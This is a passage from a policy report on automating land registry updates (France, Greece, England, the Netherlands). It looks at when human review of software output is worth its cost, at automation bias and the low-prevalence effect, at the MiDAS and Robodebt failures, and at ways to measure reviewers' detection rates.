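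### Fewer surveyors, more checks

France had the equivalent of 1,156 full-time cadastral surveyors at the start of 2015 and 816 ten years later, a fall of 29%. Much of the fall came before Foncier innovant, so the software cannot be the only cause. But some staff fear that the DGFiP will use the software to justify further cuts.

Pirès Beaune and Amiel report that the unions also expect the quality of the map to suffer. The unions consider the software's placement of buildings imprecise. They worry that surveyors will spend their time checking shapes on a screen and lose the local knowledge they bring to municipal tax commissions.

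The DGFiP replied that it had reaffirmed the surveyors' role and recently increased recruitment, which should end these fears. In an earlier answer, also published by the Assemblée nationale, the ministry had said more directly that it wanted surveyors to spend half their time on tax work in 2022, so it would update buildings on the map by means other than ground surveys. Surveyors would continue to update parcels and resurvey parts of the map.

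Higher recruitment does not fully address the unions' objections, because the review depends on surveyors. An official can request an on-site measurement only if a surveyor has time to make it. Officials also have many shapes to check. If 60% of the reported buildings are false, they have to examine about 700,000 shapes to add 280,000 buildings to the map, in only a third of the departments.

The tax office in Puy-de-Dôme, however, told the two members of parliament that its staff had been reluctant at first but now found that the software saved them time. France Urbaine, an association of large cities, argued for comparing Foncier innovant with what on-site inspections would have achieved for the same money. That is a fair test of value for money, but the DGFiP would need to know how many buildings each method misses.

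### Approving a legal assessment in Greece

The Greek cadastre has developed software that drafts assessments of property contracts for approval. According to OECD's *Cadastre* (2025), an entry supplied by Greece's national contact point, the software reads a contract, determines its type and applies the relevant legal rules. The entry lists faster work and fewer errors as expected benefits but gives no figures for either, or for how many drafts the reviewers reject.

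Formally, this is full review, as in France, but approving a legal assessment is harder than deciding whether a shape is a building. If the software misses a neighbour's right of way granted on page 9 of a contract, the draft will still look complete, and a reviewer who reads only the draft will have no reason to object. To find the omission, they have to read the contract, which takes almost as long as doing the assessment from the start.

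A designer can make review easier by linking every statement in the draft to its source passage and marking the passages the software did not use. The reviewer can then check whether any unused passage contains a right or a condition. The authority has to measure how often reviewers find such omissions in practice.

### Applications that England completes without a caseworker

HM Land Registry keeps the state-guaranteed register for England and Wales, which contains more than 27 million titles. In October 2022 it received around 18,000 applications a day to change existing titles, and software completed 29% of them, or more than 5,200, according to HM Land Registry's *Making our services more efficient* (2022). Most were discharges, which remove a mortgage from the register.

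The agency has since added other types. HM Land Registry's *How we're modernising our digital services to deliver faster land registration* (2025) explains that software can now remove a deceased owner's name. The software also handled "30,000 additional charge applications" in one financial year. A charge is a debt secured on the property, such as a mortgage. HM Land Registry's *Annual Report and Accounts 2025-26* (2026) adds the severance of a joint tenancy, after which a surviving co-owner no longer automatically receives the whole property.

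Residential mortgages are due to follow in 2026/27, according to Legal Futures' *Land Registry eyes “step-change in automation” with digital remortgage*. Caseworkers still handle first registrations, new leases and transfers of part of a property, which usually require more judgement.

It is unclear what share of updates software completes today. The agency once aimed to automate up to 70% of updates by 2025, according to the title of Legal Futures' *Up to 70% of land register updates to be automated by 2025*. Under its later strategy, it aims to automate almost all simple requests by 2035, according to Legal Futures' *Land Registry “will automate all simple requests” by 2035*.

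According to the annual report, customers submit 98% of applications digitally, but a caseworker may still process them. Software also answers 90% of requests for guaranteed information, such as official copies, but these requests do not change the register.

Instead of a caseworker reviewing the application, software checks it before the customer submits it and compares key details with the register. HM Land Registry's *Testing our approach to faster sustainable services* (2023) argues that these checks, with others after submission, could replace most of what caseworkers do by hand.

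Software cannot check facts that the register does not contain, such as what happened between buyer and seller. HM Land Registry wants a regulated lawyer to confirm personally that this information is true. The reason given in its *Automation in land registration* (2021) is that the output can be trusted only as far as the input.

The lawyer knows more about the transaction than a caseworker, so the lawyer's check may well catch mistakes that a caseworker would miss. But a lawyer who misunderstood which of two plots their client was buying will confirm the wrong one in good faith. In a comment on the agency's post, a reader asked whether innocent buyers and lenders would be protected from errors these trusted lawyers make.

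Owners can also catch wrong updates if they sign up for Property Alert, a free service that notifies them when somebody applies to change their property's records. It had just over 900,000 active accounts in early 2026, compared with 27 million titles, so most wrong updates would probably not trigger an alert.

The agency also uses artificial intelligence to read old council records for a separate register of local land charges, such as planning conditions and tree preservation orders. For the London borough of Newham, the work took four people four weeks instead of an estimated 20 people three months, and the output passed every quality check. Those passes are stronger evidence of accuracy if the checkers examined many records. If they had sampled 300 and found no mistakes, for example, the error rate could still have been 1%.

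HM Land Registry is directing automation at common, simple transactions. This is a sensible way to reduce the chance of error, because simple applications give software fewer opportunities to be wrong. But a mistake in a simple update can still be expensive. Discharging a mortgage involves little more than deleting an entry, yet if the software deletes the wrong entry, a bank may lose its security for a loan.

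### When a review is worth its cost

An authority can combine the chance of error and its cost in a simple rule. Let

- *p* be the chance that the update is wrong,
- *c* be the cost if the error enters the record,
- *d* be the reviewer's detection rate, and
- *r* be the cost of the review.

Without a review, the expected loss is *p* × *c*. With a review, the authority pays *r*, and the error still gets through with probability 1 − *d*, so the total is *r* + *p* × (1 − *d*) × *c*. The review is cheaper when

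*p* × *c* × *d* > *r*

Suppose a review costs 4, an error costs 2,000 and reviewers catch 80% of errors. The authority should then review an update if *p*, the chance that it is wrong, is above 4 / (2,000 × 0.8), which is 0.25%. Reviewing an update with a 1% chance of being wrong prevents an expected loss of 16, which is more than the review costs, but at a 0.1% chance the expected loss prevented is only 1.60.

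The threshold depends heavily on the kind of error. With the invented costs used earlier for setting tolerances, it ranges from one in ten to one in 20,000:

| Error | Cost | Review if the chance of error is above |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong address | 50 | 10% |
| Shifted boundary | 2,000 | 0.25% |
| Wrong owner | 100,000 | 0.005% |

If an update could be wrong in several ways, the authority should calculate *p* × *c* × *d* for each and add the results. In the earlier example, wrong addresses and shifted boundaries together gave an expected loss of 4.25 per update. A reviewer who catches 80% of these errors saves an average of 3.40, which is less than the review costs. If the update also changes the owner, the expected loss rises to 14.25 and the saving to 11.40, so the authority should review the update.

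The rule supports France's decision to check everything. If 60% of detections are wrong, a review that costs 4 is worthwhile whenever a false entry costs more than about 8. If 29% are wrong, that threshold rises to about 17. A wrong tax demand surely costs the owner and the tax office more than either amount in time alone.

Whether a person should review England's discharges depends on what a caseworker would add to the automatic checks. The detection rate in the rule should be the share of errors missed by those checks that the caseworker would catch. A caseworker who compares the same names and numbers as the software may catch only 5% of them. Even with an error cost of 100,000, a review would be worthwhile only if more than 0.08% of discharges were wrong. A caseworker who telephoned the lender might catch 80%, but the call would cost more than 4.

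By the same reasoning, review is pointless when the reviewer lacks the evidence to detect an error. A person who sees only an aerial photograph can't tell who owns the pool in it, so *d* is close to zero for ownership errors. The authority has to give the reviewer better evidence or find another safeguard.

Reviewers also reject some correct updates, and the rule should include the cost of these mistakes. If they wrongly reject 0.5% of correct updates, and each wrong rejection costs 200 in delay and extra work, the average cost of a review rises by about 1. This raises the threshold in the example from 0.25% to about 0.31%.

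If the authority has too few reviewers to check every update that exceeds the threshold, it should start with those where review prevents the most expected loss per unit of money spent. Suppose a boundary check costs 4 and prevents an expected loss of 16, while a check of a complicated deed costs 20 and prevents an expected loss of 40. The deed check prevents more loss than one boundary check, but for the same 20 the authority could check five boundaries and prevent an expected loss of 80.

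Some updates should go to a person regardless of the calculation. If the law requires a registrar to judge whether a drawing is clear enough, a low chance of error does not remove that duty. As with tolerances, an authority may want a stricter rule where somebody could lose their home because of an error and receive no compensation.

### When the confidence score is wrong

To apply the rule to individual updates, the authority needs a value of *p* for each one. The obvious source is the software's confidence score. If the score is 99.9%, *p* should be 0.1%.

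Using the software's confidence scores to decide which updates a person must review works only if the scores are well calibrated, meaning that they match how often the software is right. About one in 1,000 updates with a score of 99.9% should be wrong. Many neural networks are overconfident, so the actual error rate may be much higher.

Suppose the software gives 100,000 updates a score of 99.9%, but 1% of them are wrong. With a threshold of 0.25%, the authority reviews none of them and saves 400,000. But 1,000 errors enter the record, and reviewers would have caught 800 of them. At 2,000 each, those 800 errors cost 1.6 million, four times what the authority saved.

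To test calibration, the authority can group updates by score, have people check a random sample from each group, and compare the measured error rate with the one that the score implies. The figures here are invented:

| Chance of error according to the score | Updates checked | Errors found | Measured error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 10,000 | 4 | 0.04% |
| 0.2% | 10,000 | 60 | 0.6% |
| 1% | 2,000 | 50 | 2.5% |
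| 10% | 500 | 60 | 12% |

The scores in the bottom two rows are too optimistic, but those updates need review either way because they are still above the 0.25% threshold. The harm is in the second row, where updates would skip review based on their scores even though their measured error rate is more than twice the threshold. The authority should apply the rule to the measured rates and use the scores only to sort updates into groups.

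Scores can also be right on average but wrong for particular kinds of document, just as a low overall error rate can hide a high one for handwritten deeds. The authority should therefore test calibration separately for each type of document and each region where the software might perform differently.

To choose which updates a person must review, the authority needs scores that are well calibrated and also clearly lower for the updates that turn out to be wrong. If 0.1% of all updates are wrong and the software gives every update a score of 99.9%, the scores are perfectly calibrated but useless for this choice.

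Designers should also check whether a score covers the whole update or only a single word or number in it. Software that reads documents often scores each one separately. Because the chances of error add up, each word or number can have a chance of error below the review threshold while the chance of an error somewhere in the update is well above it.

Finally, a score covers only the question the software was trained to answer. A detector may be 99% certain that a photograph shows a pool, and be right, but the score doesn't show whether the pool is taxable or which neighbour owns it. A program can also read every word of a deed correctly when somebody has uploaded the wrong one. For errors like these, the authority has to estimate *p* from past cases.

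### Reviewing a random sample of the rest

Under exception review, which Kadaster now describes for its field sketches, people check only the updates that the software flags, so the authority learns nothing about the others. If notaries adopt a new form and the software misreads it with high confidence, nobody will check the result until an owner complains.

The authority therefore has to review a random sample of unflagged updates as well. By the rule above, each of these reviews is likely to cost more than it saves by correcting an individual entry. The sample is still worthwhile because a review can reveal a faulty rule, and finding one that would have affected 10,000 updates is worth far more than correcting a single entry.

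Suppose the software processes 100,000 updates a month and flags 5,000 of them for review. Reviewers find 300 errors in the flagged updates. They also check a sample of 1,000 of the 95,000 unflagged updates and find one error. The best estimate is that about 95 unflagged updates are wrong, so the software flagged about 300 of 395 errors, or 76%. Without the sample, the authority would know only about the 300 errors in the flagged updates.

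One error in 1,000 gives only a rough estimate, and the unflagged updates could plausibly contain as many as 450 errors. The estimate improves as the authority combines results from several months, provided the software and the documents stay the same.

A sample of this size is better at detecting sudden changes:

| Error rate among unflagged updates | Chance of finding at least one error in 1,000 | In 3,000 |
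|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 39% | 78% |
| 0.2% | 86% | 99.8% |
| 1% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

At 4 per review, checking 1,000 updates a month costs 4,000. Reviewing all 95,000 would cost 380,000.

The sample has to be random. Reviewers who choose the cases may pick short deeds or familiar streets, and selecting the cases with low confidence scores will miss errors that the software scored with high confidence. The authority can draw extra cases from groups where errors do more harm, such as changes of owner, as long as it weights the results to correct for the oversampling.

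Feld (2026), in *Les moyens de la direction générale des finances publiques*, reports that France's tax authority, the DGFiP, gave up random audits because it put revenue first. A random audit usually brings in less money than one aimed at a suspicious return, but without random audits the agency lacks the data to estimate total tax evasion. Feld, a member of parliament, recommends bringing them back. Land authorities face a similar temptation to stop checking unflagged updates, since a reviewer will find few errors in them and may seem to be wasting time.

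The authority should decide in advance what it will do when the sample contains an error. It should at least search for other errors with the same cause. If the measured error rate for a type of update rises above the review threshold, people should review all updates of that type until the developers have fixed the fault and a new sample confirms the fix.

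## Measuring whether reviewers catch the errors

The rule for deciding which updates need review depends on the detection rate, which the examples so far have assumed. If 1% of updates are wrong and reviewers catch 70% of those, 0.3% of updates are still wrong after review. If reviewers catch only 20%, 0.8% are still wrong, and the authority is paying for a review that misses most of the errors. In both cases somebody has approved every update, so the authority can't tell from the approvals alone which case it is in.

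### Going along with the software

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines automation bias as the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) examines how EU law tries to counter this bias.

Automation bias leads to two kinds of error, according to *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021). In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice despite evidence against it, for instance by approving a boundary that contradicts the field sketch. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the software gave no warning, for instance by not looking for an easement that the software missed.

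The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomized experiment in which 2,784 people checked suggested annotations. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when correcting took extra work, or when they had a favourable attitude to AI. Correcting also takes extra work on many review screens, where approving a boundary takes one click but correcting it means redrawing the line and perhaps writing a reason.

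Reviewers can feel careful and still miss errors. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people programming tasks to complete with an AI agent. The agent's code was sometimes correct, sometimes failed visibly, and sometimes contained a defect that passed the automatic checks. Participants often missed these defects while feeling highly confident. Some made only generic checks, and others saw evidence of the defect but misread it.

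A visible failure made participants more alert, but only briefly. Of the 24 participants who met the silent defect right after a visible failure, 12 resolved it, compared with only 1 of the 11 who met it one task later. The groups were small and the work was programming, not land registration, but the result is still relevant because a land authority needs its reviewers to find wrong updates that pass every automatic check.

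A better display may not help reviewers catch more errors. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports user studies in which people missed small but important errors when they read a long list of an agent's steps. The researchers then designed a display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People using it found errors faster and felt more confident, but they were not meaningfully more accurate. An authority that judged the display by speed and user satisfaction would have considered it a success despite the lack of a meaningful gain in accuracy.

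### Officials who don't defer

Other experiments found much less deference. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), participants made an identification themselves, then saw an AI system's recommendation and could change their answer. The researchers counted it as automation bias when someone abandoned their own answer to follow wrong advice. The rate was 9.0% in the general public and 3.9% at West Point, the US military academy. Making people answer first probably kept both rates down, since Green reports that this technique can improve decisions. The experiment measured only errors of commission (acting on wrong advice).

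Participants' familiarity with the work may partly explain why some studies find automation bias and others do not. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. Those four all tested experts on tasks that resembled their own work. Many participants in the other studies were paid online workers with no stake in the result, who earn more by finishing quickly. Among the studies that found the bias, the evidence was much weaker in those that tested experts on realistic tasks.

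This is encouraging for land authorities, whose reviewers are experts doing their own job. But a clerk with a daily target also has a reason to finish quickly.

Officials may also defer selectively. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc asked participants to assess teachers using a prediction of performance that other evidence contradicted. The researchers found no automation bias, since participants were no more inclined to follow an algorithm's prediction than a human expert's. In a second experiment, they varied the teachers' ethnic background. Participants were more inclined to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher was from a negatively stereotyped minority, whether the prediction came from an algorithm or a person.

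*‘Just like I thought’* reports a similar pattern among Dutch police officers, who tested a realistic mock system for predicting crime. They followed its recommendations when these matched their own professional judgement. Explaining the recommendations did not affect their trust.

If land officials behave the same way, they will catch an absurd error, such as a parcel in the sea, and miss one that fits their expectations. A boundary that runs along a hedge looks right even if the deed puts it two metres away. Their detection rate on absurd errors would then be a poor guide to their rate on plausible ones.

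### Missing errors because they are rare

People also miss a larger share of what they are looking for when it rarely appears, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. In the experiment that established it, people missed 7% of targets when 50% of images contained one and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Researchers have since found the effect in searches of baggage scans and mammograms.

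Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. How many targets a person finds depends on sensitivity (how well the person can tell a target from everything else) and the criterion (how much evidence the person wants before reporting one). The rarity of targets had no reliable effect on sensitivity but greatly raised the criterion. Professionals, such as radiologists and airport screeners, were not significantly less affected than novices.

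In an invented example, two reviewers check the same 10,000 updates, of which 100 are wrong, and differ only in their criterion, the strength of evidence they need to reject an update. They are equally good at telling wrong updates from correct ones, with a sensitivity of 3 in signal detection theory. This means that the evidence of error is on average three standard deviations stronger for wrong updates than for correct ones. The lenient reviewer rejects an update if it looks more like the wrong ones than the correct ones. The strict reviewer also takes into account that only 1% are wrong, and so needs much stronger evidence to reject one.

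| | Rejects on moderate evidence | Rejects on strong evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong updates caught | 93 | 49 |
| Wrong updates missed | 7 | 51 |
| Correct updates rejected | 661 | 12 |
| All mistakes | 668 | 63 |

A manager who counts every mistake equally will prefer the reviewer in the right-hand column, who makes less than a tenth as many mistakes but lets half the errors into the register. Raising the criterion is therefore a sensible response to rare errors if missing an error does no more harm than rejecting a correct update. Where a missed error does far more harm, as when the register names the wrong owner, the authority has to tell its reviewers so and stop counting rejected correct updates against them.

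It is uncertain how strongly the effect applies to land records. Caruso and colleagues found signs of publication bias, since smaller studies reported larger shifts. In most of the studies, targets appeared in 2% to 5% of cases. Few tested rates below 1%, though the error rate in many land updates would be that low. Participants also searched images, which is closer to checking an aerial photograph than to comparing a deed with a form.

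The effect was larger when participants learned after each case whether they had been right. When targets are rare, that feedback mostly confirms that there was nothing to find. Land reviewers seldom get feedback this quickly, so the laboratory figures may overstate the effect on them.

The cause of the misses is also less settled than the statistics suggest. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) tested 60 people with targets in 10% or 50% of cases and attributed most of the misses to wandering attention. If they are right, shorter sessions and more varied work might help more than new instructions.

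More accurate software can therefore make its reviewers less effective. With the original figures, cutting the software's error rate from 50% to 1% reduces the errors that reach the record from 3.5% of cases to 0.3%. This is a reduction by a factor of about 12, instead of the 50 it would be if reviewers still caught the same share of errors. An authority that measured the detection rate during an early trial, when the software made many mistakes, should not assume the same rate once the software has improved.

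### Adding a second reviewer

A second reviewer seems an easy remedy. If the first reviewer leaves 0.3% of updates wrong, as above, and a second independently catches 70% of those, only 0.09% remain. In general, with an error rate *p* and detection rates *d*₁ and *d*₂, the share of all updates that are wrong and still get through is

*p* × (1 − *d*₁) × (1 − *d*₂)

The formula holds only if the second reviewer is as likely to catch an error the first reviewer missed as one the first reviewer caught. Two reviewers who see the same screen and the same software suggestion are not independent in this sense.

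Suppose 100 of 10,000 updates are wrong, and 25 of these errors can't be seen on the review screen because it doesn't show the relevant page of the deed. The first reviewer catches 70 of the 75 visible errors. A second reviewer using the same screen can find at most the other five. At least 0.25% of updates therefore remain wrong, almost three times the 0.09% that the formula gives.

A second reviewer is more independent if they read the deed without seeing the software's suggestion or the first reviewer's decision. Even then, both reviewers may misread the same blurred word, and the second may be less careful because somebody has already looked. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reports that experiments on image searches have given mixed results on whether a second searcher reduces the low-prevalence effect.

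### Fraud findings in Michigan

Two government failures show what happens when an agency removes checks or assumes that they work. Both systems applied rules to existing data, as much land software does, but neither was a land register or depended on machine learning.

Michigan's unemployment agency was in financial trouble after the Great Recession. The state's unemployment rate had peaked at 15.3%, and the agency owed the federal government $3.8 billion in 2010, according to the University of Michigan's Ford School (2024). The state auditor found that the agency might have overlooked millions of dollars in overpayments. The agency hired private companies to build MiDAS, an automated system for verifying eligibility and detecting fraud.

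Government Technology reports that MiDAS ran without human backup from 1 October 2013 to 7 August 2015 and decided cases dating back to 2007. It flagged 53,633 cases as fraud, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). The state later reviewed some of these cases and found that 93% of the fraud findings it reviewed were wrong.

In 2017 the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency said it was reviewing about 50,000 fraud cases involving some 40,000 people. Its *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) divides them into more than 20,000 that its computer system, MiDAS, had decided alone and roughly 28,000 that MiDAS had identified but in which staff had "some level" of involvement. The agency has acknowledged that MiDAS falsely accused about 20,000 people when it worked alone. Government Technology describes the error rate in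 the cases with staff involvement as lower but still significant.

This suggests that staff involvement helped but did not make the findings reliable. It does not show how often staff caught errors, because the cases they saw may have differed from the others, and "some level" of involvement could mean anything from reading the file to pressing a button.

Even attentive reviewers could not have made this software's accusations reliable. If 93 of 100 accusations were wrong and reviewers caught 70% of the errors, they would drop 65 accusations and let 35 stand, of which 28, or 80%, would still be wrong. To reduce that share to 1%, they would have to catch more than 99.9% of the errors. Similarly, in France's review of detected buildings, with 60% of detections false and reviewers catching 70% of those errors, about 31% of the accepted shapes would be false.

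Comparing a handful of MiDAS's findings with the original files in the first week would almost certainly have revealed an error. If 93% of findings are wrong, the chance that two picked at random are both right is less than 1 in 200. MiDAS went on deciding cases alone for 22 months.

### Australia's Robodebt

The Australian scheme known as Robodebt sought to recover supposed overpayments from people on benefits. Before it began, when the income people had reported differed from the income in tax records, staff manually reviewed the files most likely to contain an overpayment, about 20,000 a year. According to the law blog barnoldlaw (2023), a compliance officer looked through the file and contacted the recipient to see whether there was a simple explanation. If there wasn't, the officer required the employer to supply more specific pay information. The department raised a debt, if at all,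 only after these checks.

Under Robodebt, the department could raise a debt from the tax data even though neither the employer nor the recipient had confirmed it. The scheme largely removed the officer's inquiries, which had been the check. BTW Media describes the result as burden shifting: people could ask for a review, but they had to show that an official demand was wrong.

The tax data could not support such demands because they gave a total for a period of employment, while benefits depended on income in each fortnight. The scheme averaged the total across fortnights. Suppose somebody earned 26,000 dollars in the first half of a year, then lost the job and lived on benefits in the second half with no other income. Averaging assigned 1,000 dollars to each of the year's 26 fortnights. The person therefore appeared to have 1,000 dollars of undeclared income in every fortnight on benefits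 and to owe money back, when they owed nothing.

A clerk who checked Robodebt's income averaging would have found the division correct, and would have needed payslips to discover the error. The old procedure collected payslips where necessary. *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* concluded that averaging, as the scheme used it, was inaccurate and did not comply with the law.

LSJ's *Crude cruel and unlawful robodebt royal commission findings* reports that one government department received legal advice in November 2014 that the proposed averaging did not comply with legislation, but that there is no evidence it passed this on at the time to the department developing the scheme. However, a January 2015 briefing to the responsible minister identified a possible need to change the law.

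Services Australia, which now runs these benefits, dates the pilot to early 2015 and the end of the scheme to late 2019, so the error lasted nearly five years. The debts went back to the 2010–11 financial year. Outside checks did not stop the error either. Several oversight bodies held inquiries, and tribunal members repeatedly struck down debts based on averaging, as Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* recounts. Each tribunal decision corrected only one person's debt, so the rule still applied to everyone else.

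Some staff remained involved throughout. According to BTW Media, the scheme began in 2015 with a manual stage, moved online in 2016 and later involved more staff again. Putting people back does little good if the procedure no longer gives them the evidence they need to find the error. In its response to the commission, the Australian Government promised that humans would be "put back at the centre" of services, but this leaves open what they will check.

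### Green's case against relying on review

Ben Green, then at the University of Michigan, argues that promises of human oversight can do harm. He examined 41 laws, guidelines and other documents that call for people to oversee government algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions made solely by a machine, 14 emphasize that an official must be free to depart from the algorithm's advice, and seven require "meaningful" oversight.

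Green finds little evidence that human oversight of algorithms works. An agency can avoid a ban on solely automated decisions by having somebody approve them without checking. Officials who can overrule an algorithm often do so when it is right and follow it when it is wrong. Police in London, for example, judged a facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they were. None of the documents that call for meaningful oversight defines it. Training reduces automation bias but doesn't eliminate it.

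He then argues that ineffective oversight is worse than none, because policymakers adopt faulty software they would otherwise have rejected, expecting a person to catch its mistakes. When something goes wrong, the agency and the supplier can blame that person. After Detroit police arrested a man on the basis of a wrong facial recognition match, the police chief, who had himself said that the system was wrong 96% of the time, blamed sloppy investigators.

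A land authority could buy software that misreads one deed in 20, reassure the public that a clerk approves every update, and then discipline the clerk when an owner loses a sale because of an error. The decision to buy the software and the daily quota that left the clerk a minute per deed would go unexamined.

As a remedy, Green proposes putting the burden of proof on the agency. It would have to justify in writing why an algorithm suits the decision at all, and run experiments showing that people can oversee it. Ideally, the experiments would first involve members of the public and then the officials who will use the algorithm. The public or an elected body would have to approve the justification before the agency could use the algorithm. Afterwards, the agency would keep monitoring how its staff respond to the algorithm.

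Green does not want governments to drop human review, and some evidence supports keeping it. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, child welfare staff overrode many of an algorithm's errors.

The case for review is stronger in land registration than in much of the research that Green cites, because a reviewer can often check an update against the deed, which names the buyer, and the sketch, which gives the distance. This makes errors easier to catch and makes it possible to count how many the reviewer caught. Review of predictions about people can rarely be tested so directly. For example, a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend cannot look up the answer.

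Green would let software make most decisions where the algorithm has proved trustworthy and little discretion is needed, and he warns that too much human involvement could make those decisions worse. England's automatic removal of mortgages may be such a case, provided HM Land Registry has measured the errors. But his argument rules out counting a reviewer as a safeguard before anyone has tested whether the reviewer catches errors.

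### Planting errors

The most direct test is to put updates with known errors into the reviewers' ordinary work and count how many they reject. Airports already test baggage screeners this way. Software inserts the image of a gun or explosive into the scan of a passenger's bag and afterwards displays a message that it was a test. Becker and colleagues note that in the United States, screeners whose monthly results fall below a set standard must take further training.

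How many errors to plant depends on how precisely the authority wants to know the rate. If reviewers catch 70% of the planted errors, the true detection rate is likely to lie in these ranges:

| Errors planted | Errors caught | 95% range for the detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 21 | 52–83% |
| 100 | 70 | 60–78% |
| 400 | 280 | 65–74% |

The planted errors should resemble the errors the software makes. The best source is the authority's own tests, where checkers have found updates the software got wrong. Invented errors tend to be too obvious. The authority also needs a separate catch rate for each kind of error that matters, because reviewers might catch 95% of misspelt names and 20% of missing easements. An average of the two would depend mostly on how many of each the tester chose to plant.

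Planting test errors also changes the detection rate it is meant to measure. In an experiment by Becker and colleagues, 102 students searched for a target, the letter T, among L shapes. Only 10% of the ordinary displays contained a target. When the researchers added 50 test displays with feedback, the students found more of the targets in the ordinary displays. Later experiments suggested that this happened because targets seemed more common, not because of the feedback alone.

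An authority that adds 50 planted errors to 1,000 updates containing 10 real ones raises the error rate from 1% to nearly 6%. Reviewers will probably catch more of the real errors as a result, but the measured catch rate then applies only while the planting continues. If an authority tests its reviewers for a month, publishes a good result and stops planting errors, the catch rate may fall.

The benefit of planting errors is also narrow. When Becker and colleagues had participants look for both a T and an O, participants detected each letter better the more often it appeared in the test displays. Planting only misspelt names may make reviewers better at spotting errors in names but do little to help them spot errors in easements.

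A planted error that a reviewer misses must never take effect in a legal register. The software should therefore give planted updates a mark that reviewers can't see, and block them from the register whatever the reviewer decides. Someone should test that block before planting the first error.

### Doing the work again without the suggestion

Blind re-entry measures real errors instead of planted ones. A second person enters the data from the deed or field sketch without seeing the software's output or the reviewer's decision. As in the accuracy tests, somebody then checks every difference between the new entry and the software's output against the source.

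Suppose the authority draws 2,000 updates at random before review. Re-entry shows that the software got 20 of them wrong. The ordinary reviewers, who didn't know which updates were in the sample, rejected 14 of those 20 and approved six. The error rate is 1%, the detection rate is 70%, and 0.3% of updates are wrong but still approved.

Blind re-entry is more realistic than planting errors, because nobody has altered the reviewers' work, but it yields few errors. With 20 errors, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 48% to 85%. Planting 100 errors gives a more precise estimate with far less effort. An authority can use planted errors for routine monitoring and occasional blind re-entry to check whether the planted errors are realistic.

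The sample of updates to be rechecked must include ones that the reviewers approved, because any errors they missed will be among those. Rechecking only the rejected updates shows only how often the reviewers were wrong to reject.

Comparing the results of two independent reviewers also gives an estimate of how many errors both missed. If one finds 70 errors, the other finds 60, and 42 are the same, the estimated total is 70 × 60 / 42, or 100. They found 88 different errors between them, so about 12 remain. If the reviewers share a screen, the estimated total will be too low, making the review look more effective than it is. In the earlier example with 25 invisible errors, two reviewers who each found 70 of the 75 visible ones would have about 65 in common. The formula would give a total of about 75 and a detection rate of 93% for each reviewer, when the true rate was 70%.

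### Signs in the logs

Review software already records how long reviewers spend on each case and how often they reject an update, but these figures are easy to misread.

In the programming experiment, participants who found the silent defects tended to spend longer on the task. If a deed takes three minutes to read and half the approvals take less than ten seconds, reviewers aren't reading the deeds in those cases. A long review is much weaker evidence that the reviewer read the deed, because they may have been on the telephone. If the authority rewards long reviews, reviewers can leave the deed open on the screen without reading it.

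The rejection rate sets an upper limit on the detection rate. If blind re-entry shows that 1% of updates are wrong and reviewers reject 0.2%, they can't be catching more than a fifth of the errors. But if they reject 1%, they may be catching all of the errors or none, since the rejected updates could all be correct. Green notes that some guidance treats frequent disagreement with an algorithm as evidence of meaningful oversight. A reviewer could meet that standard by rejecting many updates at random.

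A falling rejection rate is also ambiguous, because the software may have improved or the reviewers may have stopped looking. If reviewers still catch as many planted errors as before, the software has probably improved.

The measured detection rate then replaces the assumed rate of 80% in the review rule, which gave the earlier threshold of a 0.25% chance of error. If the measured rate is 30%, the threshold rises to about 0.67%, so fewer updates go to reviewers even though they are missing more errors than assumed. Reviewing less would save money but leave the register less accurate than planned. If the residual error rate then exceeds the tolerance, the authority has to give its reviewers better evidence and more time, or keep the software from making those updates until it makes fewer mistakes.

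## Auditing the system before it changes the record

An authority can run all the tests described so far itself. But by then it has spent money on the software and wants to use it, so someone outside the project should check whether the evidence is good enough and what else could go wrong. The Netherlands has published such an audit for Kadastrale Kaart Next, the programme in which Kadaster is rebuilding the cadastral map from old field sketches.

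The housing minister asked the Adviescollege ICT-toetsing, an independent board that reviews government IT projects, to examine the programme before production started. The board gave its advice in a seven-page letter, *Definitief BIT-advies Kadastrale Kaart Next* (2022).

### What the Dutch reviewers examined

The reviewers worked from 16 May to 7 July 2022. They interviewed people, read documents, and analysed data and source code. The letter does not name the interviewees or describe what the reviewers looked for in the code.

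The board was satisfied with the technology and thought the planned gain in accuracy was feasible, because Kadaster had prepared carefully and had learned from similar projects, including one in Australia. A proof of concept had also confirmed that the software could interpret the sketches and put them in the right place.

However, the letter gives no error rate. A proof of concept shows that software can do a task but doesn't establish how often it fails. The reviewers had access to data and may have seen error rates, but the published advice is not evidence that the software is accurate enough for a legal register.

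The board mainly asked whether a 35-million-euro programme would deliver its benefits. Kadaster's cost-benefit analysis predicted a net gain of 92 to 266 million euros, of which only 5 million would go to Kadaster. Much of the rest would go to developers and public bodies, who would need fewer surveys. These gains depend on somebody publishing the new map, so the board looked closely at what would happen after the software had finished.

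### What Kadaster had not worked out

Kadaster did not know how many parcels would get a larger or smaller registered area. Dutch municipalities use the area when they value property, so even a correct change could raise an owner's tax bill. The cost-benefit analysis left out such costs to owners, and Kadaster did not know who else relied on the old figures.

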